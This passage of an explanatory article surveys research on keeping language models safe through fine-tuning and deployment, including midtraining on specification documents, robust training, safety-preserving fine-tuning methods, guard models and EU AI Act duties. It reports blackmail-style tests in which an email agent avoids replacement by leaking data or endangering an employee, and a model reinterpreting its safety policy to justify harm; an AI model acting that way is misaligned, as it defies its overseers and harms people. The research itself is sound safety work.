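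The documents therefore determined how the model generalised to subjects the chats didn't cover, so a mistake in the spec could generalise as widely as a good principle.

A more practical experiment tested whether midtraining helps good behaviour carry over from chat to agents. It used scenarios like Anthropic's blackmail test, in which a company's email agent could avoid being replaced by, for example, leaking data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning data contained only simple, single-turn conversations. The baseline for comparison was a version of deliberative alignment, in which the model trains on chats that include written reasoning before each answer. These are the average rates of misaligned behaviour:

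| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Chats with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then chats | 5% | 7% |

Neither midtraining nor the chats alone came close to this result. The documents normally come before chat training. According to a reply in an online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, these experiments instead added them to models that had already had chat training, because the team wanted to know whether the method could help production models.

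The main work in midtraining is producing the documents, and 41 million tokens of them were enough here, a tiny fraction of the trillions used in pretraining. Midtraining also reduced the number of chats needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and the kind of chat. But its advantage shrank as the fine-tuning data grew. When Li and colleagues increased the chats from 1,250 to 80,000, Qwen3 reached almost zero misalignment with or without midtraining, provided the chats included reasoning. A large developer that already does a lot of reasoning training might therefore gain less, although the test can't show which method is better when both score almost perfectly. This comparison also used only one training run per setting.

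The content of the spec also affects generalisation. Li and colleagues compared a spec of five bare rules with two longer versions, one that explained the values behind each rule and one that split the rules into many subrules. Both longer versions generalised better. With the bare rules, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its own safety policy to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Adding subrules reduced this to 12%, and adding explanations to 2%.

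As with Anthropic's advice chats, the researchers aimed the spec for the agentic experiment at the behaviour they then tested, in this case self-preservation.

It is also unclear how well the effect survives a deployer's fine-tuning. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) used similar documents to teach Llama 3.1 8B compassion for animals, and the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. Choudhari and Singh's booking dataset was about that size. Anthropic found that the benefits of its constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning was also aimed at harmlessness. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* applied the same two stages to Gemini 3 Flash. The chosen traits held up in situations unlike the training data, though the team credits the chat stage for this.

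### Training for the worst mix of prompts

A developer that doesn't know an application's inputs can prepare for a range of possible ones. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the developer's own distribution P. Distributionally robust training instead minimises

the largest average loss over any distribution Q with d(P, Q) ≤ ρ

where d measures how far Q is from P, and ρ sets how large a shift the developer wants to guard against. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, mainly used total variation distance for d. This is the share of probability that would have to move to turn P into Q. In the earlier example, where the developer's prompts are 98% chat and 2% tool use, ρ = 0.2 covers any mix with up to 22% tool use.

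The method reweights the examples in each training batch to make the batch's loss as high as ρ allows, which gives more weight to the examples the model currently gets most wrong. The model then trains on the reweighted batch. The method can be applied to the reward model, reinforcement learning, or direct preference optimisation, and requires only small changes to existing code.

Mandal and colleagues trained reward models based on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs from other sources. The table shows how often the models picked the better response:

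| ρ | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 96.5% | 45.0% | 81.0% | 66.8% | 72.3% |
| 0.1 | 96.6% | 44.3% | 80.8% | 68.9% | 72.7% |
| 0.2 | 97.1% | 42.5% | 80.9% | 71.4% | 72.9% |
| 0.4 | 87.2% | 33.5% | 71.2% | 52.1% | 61.0% |
| 1.0 | 60.6% | 32.3% | 48.2% | 44.7% | 46.4% |

The best average is only 0.6 points above standard training, with a standard error of about half a point on each figure. Reasoning improved, but safety didn't, and difficult chat got slightly worse. Guarding against larger shifts greatly reduced performance. At ρ = 1 the method may put all the weight in a batch on the worst example, which will often have a mistaken or debatable label.

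The agent in the earlier example, with 90% tool use, would need ρ = 0.88. At ρ = 0.8, the average had already fallen to 54.1%. So, at least for reward models, this method worked only for shifts much smaller than the move from chat to agents.

Direct preference optimisation tolerated larger values of ρ. Accuracy on preferences from MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, rose from 61.1% to 64.4% at ρ = 0.4. On a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, accuracy rose from 69.2% to 70.6% at ρ = 0.8 but fell to 64.5% at ρ = 1. A developer would need some data from outside its training distribution to choose ρ well.

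Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, give separate protection against three changes: in the mix of user groups, in the prompts, and in which response people prefer. The last is a form of concept drift. For prompts, the method nudges each prompt's internal vector in the direction that most increases the loss, then trains on the altered vector. For preferences, it assumes that up to a share ρ of the labels could be reversed. If M is how strongly the model favours the labelled response, the loss for positive M becomes

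log(1 + e^(−M)) + ρM

For ρ below one half, this loss is lowest when e^M = (1 − ρ)/ρ, which means the model gives the labelled response a probability of 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.05, raising that probability lowers the loss only until it reaches 95%, whereas in ordinary training raising it always lowers the loss.

Jian and Yang tested this with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. When they replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, accuracy fell from 86.9% to 83.2% with standard training and from 87.0% to 85.5% with their method. Replacing words with synonyms is a mild shift, and the experiment measured preferences about emotional text, not safety. The method also needs extra computation at every training step to find the worst nudge.

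Researchers disagree about whether to guard against changes in the prompts. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that more data will reduce uncertainty about prompts but not the inherent noise in human preferences, so a developer should guard only against the noise. This argument is reasonable if the developer can keep collecting prompts from the applications that matter, but less convincing for an application that doesn't exist yet, because more prompts like those already collected won't show what its users will type.

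### Safety examples and a prompt held back until use

Deployers who fine-tune can mix safety examples, such as harmful requests paired with refusals, into their task data. Bianchi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a few hundred such examples made Llama models substantially safer with little loss of ability, but that too many made the models refuse harmless requests.

A later comparison found a much higher price. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models on sorting film reviews, sorting news and solving school mathematics problems. Each cell shows the average share of responses to malicious prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe, followed by the average accuracy on the tasks:

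| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 52% / 85% | 66% / 87% | 64% / 86% | 42% / 91% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 19% / 65% | 23% / 66% | 34% / 66% | 25% / 72% |
| AsFT, which limits weight changes | 19% / 78% | 18% / 74% | 34% / 74% | 29% / 86% |
| Peng and colleagues' method | 11% / 85% | 10% / 88% | 24% / 86% | 10% / 92% |

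Llama 3's accuracy in mathematics was 29% with safety examples, compared with 76% after ordinary fine-tuning. This loss is probably avoidable, since ten safety examples were enough in Guo and colleagues' experiment. A deployer could start with a few and add more only if tests show a need. The examples should also cover the application's own dangers, since refusals to explain bomb-making may do little to stop a booking assistant from giving out room numbers.

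Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2024 that requires no extra data. The deployer fine-tunes the model without a safety prompt, then adds one to every conversation once the model is in use. In their experiments with Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5 Turbo, this preserved refusals much better than keeping the same prompt during and after fine-tuning, even when that prompt contained safety instructions.

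This method deliberately creates a covariate shift. Fine-tuning changes a model most on inputs like the training data, and the safety prompt makes deployed inputs less like that data. The same mismatch could reduce accuracy on the deployer's task. Safety instructions also tend to increase needless refusals, so the deployer should test for them. The prompt doesn't change the fine-tuned weights, so anyone who can remove it gets the less safe model.

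### Limiting what fine-tuning can change

A deployer can also restrict the training itself. Elcock and colleagues did this with a KL penalty, which limited both good and bad changes. More selective methods try to protect only the parts of the model that matter for safety.

Peng and colleagues argue that such methods should constrain both the weights and the model's internal activity. Consider a layer that multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W. If fine-tuning changes both a little, the layer's output before any further processing changes by approximately

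W Δh + ΔW h

Limiting only one of ΔW and Δh in this layer leaves the other free to change the output. The argument applies layer by layer, since h can change only if weights in earlier layers do. Freezing every weight would prevent both changes but would also stop the model from learning.

To constrain the weights, the method runs the original model on harmful prompts that it refuses and records the inputs to certain layers. During fine-tuning, it removes the part of each update that would change those layers' outputs on the recorded inputs. To constrain the activity, the method trains a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes the model's activity in terms of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The method then penalises changes in the features tied to refusal. Each constraint alone reduced harmful responses, and using both reduced them most.

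The table above shows almost no loss of accuracy, but the method has other drawbacks. The autoencoder needed about 100 million tokens of training text, 70% of it harmful prompts that the original model refuses. The deployer also needs full access to the weights, which rules out models available only through an API. Peng and colleagues tested models of up to 9 billion parameters, mainly on openly harmful requests. Nearly a quarter of Mistral's responses were still unsafe.

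*Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* uses a frozen copy of the original model as its reference. At each step, it searches for a small internal perturbation that would push the model's outputs far from the copy's, then trains the model to keep its outputs close to the copy's despite the perturbation. It also penalizes changes in the layers where safety is most vulnerable.

After harmless fine-tuning on code, finance and medicine, the protected models complied with 2.5%, 2.0% and 4.0% of harmful requests, respectively, compared with 4.5% before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate to 81% for finance and 14% for medicine. The protected model also solved 78% of a set of programming problems, compared with 72% for the ordinary one. All the harmful-compliance rates are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests a test of 200 requests. If so, the difference between 4.5% and 2.0% is only five requests,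 and it is safer to conclude that the method preserved the original safety than that it improved it.

In the same experiments, some existing defences made models less safe. Vaccine, which trains a model to withstand perturbations of its internal vectors, raised harmful compliance to 99% after medical fine-tuning and 94% after finance fine-tuning. The proposed explanation is that Vaccine uses the task loss to choose its perturbations, so when the data contains no harmful examples, they can push the model towards harmful behaviour instead of preparing it to resist. A defence designed for malicious data may therefore be the wrong choice for a deployer whose data is harmless.

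### Which repairs hold up in a common test?

Researchers usually test a new defence on their own fine-tuned models with their own judge, which makes published results hard to compare. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues built SafeTune, a software library that runs many defences under the same conditions (*A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, 2026). They fine-tuned four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on up to five kinds of harmless data and measured the average refusal rate across seven sets of harmful requests.

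The refusal rate fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and data. Mathematics data lowered it by at most 5.6 percentage points, while the everyday instructions in Dolly lowered it by 26 to 44 points. Programming data hardly affected Qwen3 4B, but cut Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6%.

The library includes three kinds of repair that change the weights. The quickest is a patch, which in its simplest form adds to the fine-tuned weights

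α × (weights of a safety-trained model − weights of the model it came from)

where α sets the strength. Constrained retraining repeats the fine-tuning with a defence in place. Unlearning trains the finished model further to make harmful answers less likely. These are the refusal rates for one leading method of each kind:

| Model and data | Original | Fine-tuned | Patch | Constrained retraining | Unlearning |
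|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

The patch took seconds and was good enough when the model had lost little safety, but the slower methods did better after larger losses. Constrained retraining takes hours and requires the original fine-tuning data, while unlearning requires a collection of harmful content.

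Most of the repaired models refused more often than the originals, which isn't necessarily good. The average counts only harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether the models also refuse more harmless ones. Deployers should test the model on harmless requests and on their own task before accepting such a repair. One method in the library, SCRUB, reduced a model's school mathematics score to zero.

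Many other defences failed. When Seth and colleagues tried them across model families, seven constrained-retraining methods, including AsFT, barely beat ordinary fine-tuning, with refusal rates at or below 22%. Yet AsFT was among the stronger alternatives in Peng and colleagues' comparison. The evidence on Vaccine also conflicts, since Seth and colleagues list it with SafeGrad, another defence, as their leading approach to constrained retraining. Differences in data, settings and scoring could explain these disagreements. Seth and colleagues also ran each test only once, although the random seed alone can change a fine-tuned model's score considerably. A deployer therefore can't choose a defence from published rankings, but can use them to decide which defences to try.

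The strength of a patch needs testing too. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, which lowered its refusal rate on one benchmark from 87.0% to 57.5%. A patch at strength α = 0.2 raised the rate to 72.0% with almost no loss of medical accuracy. In a separate run, the same patch at full strength reduced the refusal rate to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%.

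A repair can also restore general refusals without fixing the problem that matters most to the application. In another case, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its general refusal rate fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts designed to elicit unfair lending, the share of responses that justified decisions by traits such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. After a patch and further adjustments to the model's internal activity during use, the general refusal rate reached 97.5%, higher than before fine-tuning, but 83.3% of responses to the lending prompts still contained biased justifications.

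### What can a deployer do with prompts alone?

A deployer that can't change the weights can still give the model information about the application. For example, it could instruct the hotel's assistant never to confirm that a named person is staying there, and to send anyone who asks for a room number to the front desk. This is more useful than an instruction to "be safe", which contains little information about hotels. Written safety requirements also helped the teams of agents that Srinivasan and colleagues studied.

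The deployer also controls what the program puts into the prompt. If the reservation record leaves out the room number, the model can't reveal it, however a caller phrases the request. This protection works even if alignment doesn't carry over. The drawback is that a guest who really has lost a key must speak to a person.

A guard model can also screen the messages going into the assistant, its replies, or both. Suppose the assistant would carry out 30% of harmful requests, and the guard catches 90% of those cases. Only 3% of harmful requests then get a harmful response. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, the guard prevents 27 harmful responses per million messages. But if it wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages, it would also block about 10,000 of them per million. The benefit would be smaller if the guard tends to miss the same requests as the assistant, which is likely when both had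 similar training data.

Guard models have their own alignment data, so a new application can shift their inputs too, as when Llama Guard misjudged one-word answers. Fine-tuning the guard on the deployer's own harmless messages to fix this can do more damage than the original problem.

*When Safety Geometry Collapses* tested this by training three guard models on 2,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions. Granite Guardian failed completely, as described earlier, and WildGuard's harmful-compliance rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. The paper suggests that ordinary training can easily disrupt a specialised guard because the guard relies on a few internal directions to separate harmful from harmless content.

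The size of the effect is uncertain because the refusal rates come from only 20 harmful prompts, which the researchers scored by looking for keywords. By this measure, Llama Guard refused 5% of the prompts before fine-tuning and 15% afterwards, so keyword matching is probably a poor measure for a model that outputs safety labels. General instructions are also an odd choice of data for fine-tuning a guard model. Still, the breakdown of Granite Guardian's internal boundary is a serious failure however one scores its answers.

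A repair tested in the same study penalises changes along the directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts. The penalty is larger for directions where the model's activity is stronger, and it increases when training for the task and training for safety would move the weights in opposite directions. With this penalty, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the test prompts after fine-tuning, compared with 85% originally, and WildGuard's harmful-compliance rate fell to 3.6%. However, WildGuard's failures on physical harm rose from 0% to 10%, possibly because the safety examples covered that subject poorly. For most deployers, it is probably better to leave the guard's weights alone and test it on messages from the application.

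### Who is responsible for a modified model?

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models have certain duties, and someone who modifies such a model can become a provider too. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the indicative threshold at a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for others.

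A modifier that crosses the threshold must document the changes, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the added training data. For most models, these duties cover only the modification. If the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, among other duties.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than this threshold. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, so for the same model, the comparison depends only on the number of tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, a third of which is 5 trillion. If the hotel chain trains three times on 5,000 conversations of 400 tokens each, it uses 6 million tokens, about 800,000 times fewer. It would still need around 700 billion tokens to reach the fallback threshold of a third of 10²³ operations.

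The amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much safety the modification removes. Training on 100 ordinary instructions can badly weaken a model's refusals, so the chain could make its booking assistant much less safe without becoming the provider of a general-purpose model. It would still have duties under the parts of the Act that cover applications, such as telling guests that they are talking to a machine. But the threshold wouldn't prompt anyone to repeat the developer's safety tests on the altered copy.

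Seth and colleagues argue that whoever fine-tuned the model is usually best placed to measure and repair the damage, because the damage is in their copy and not in the released model. That is true of a deployer that holds the weights. A deployer that fine-tunes through a developer's API can choose the training examples and test the result, but only the developer can constrain the training or patch the weights.
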